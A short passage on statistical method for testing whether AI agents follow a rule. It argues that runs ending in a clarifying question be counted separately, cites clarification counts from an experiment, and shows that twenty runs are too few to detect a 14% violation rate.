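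Runs that end with a question instead of code should be counted separately, because an agent that asks a question has neither obeyed nor disobeyed the instruction. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 asked for clarification in 38 of 150 trials. Twenty runs are too few to test a rule that the agent must never break. An agent that breaks the rule 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a violation.
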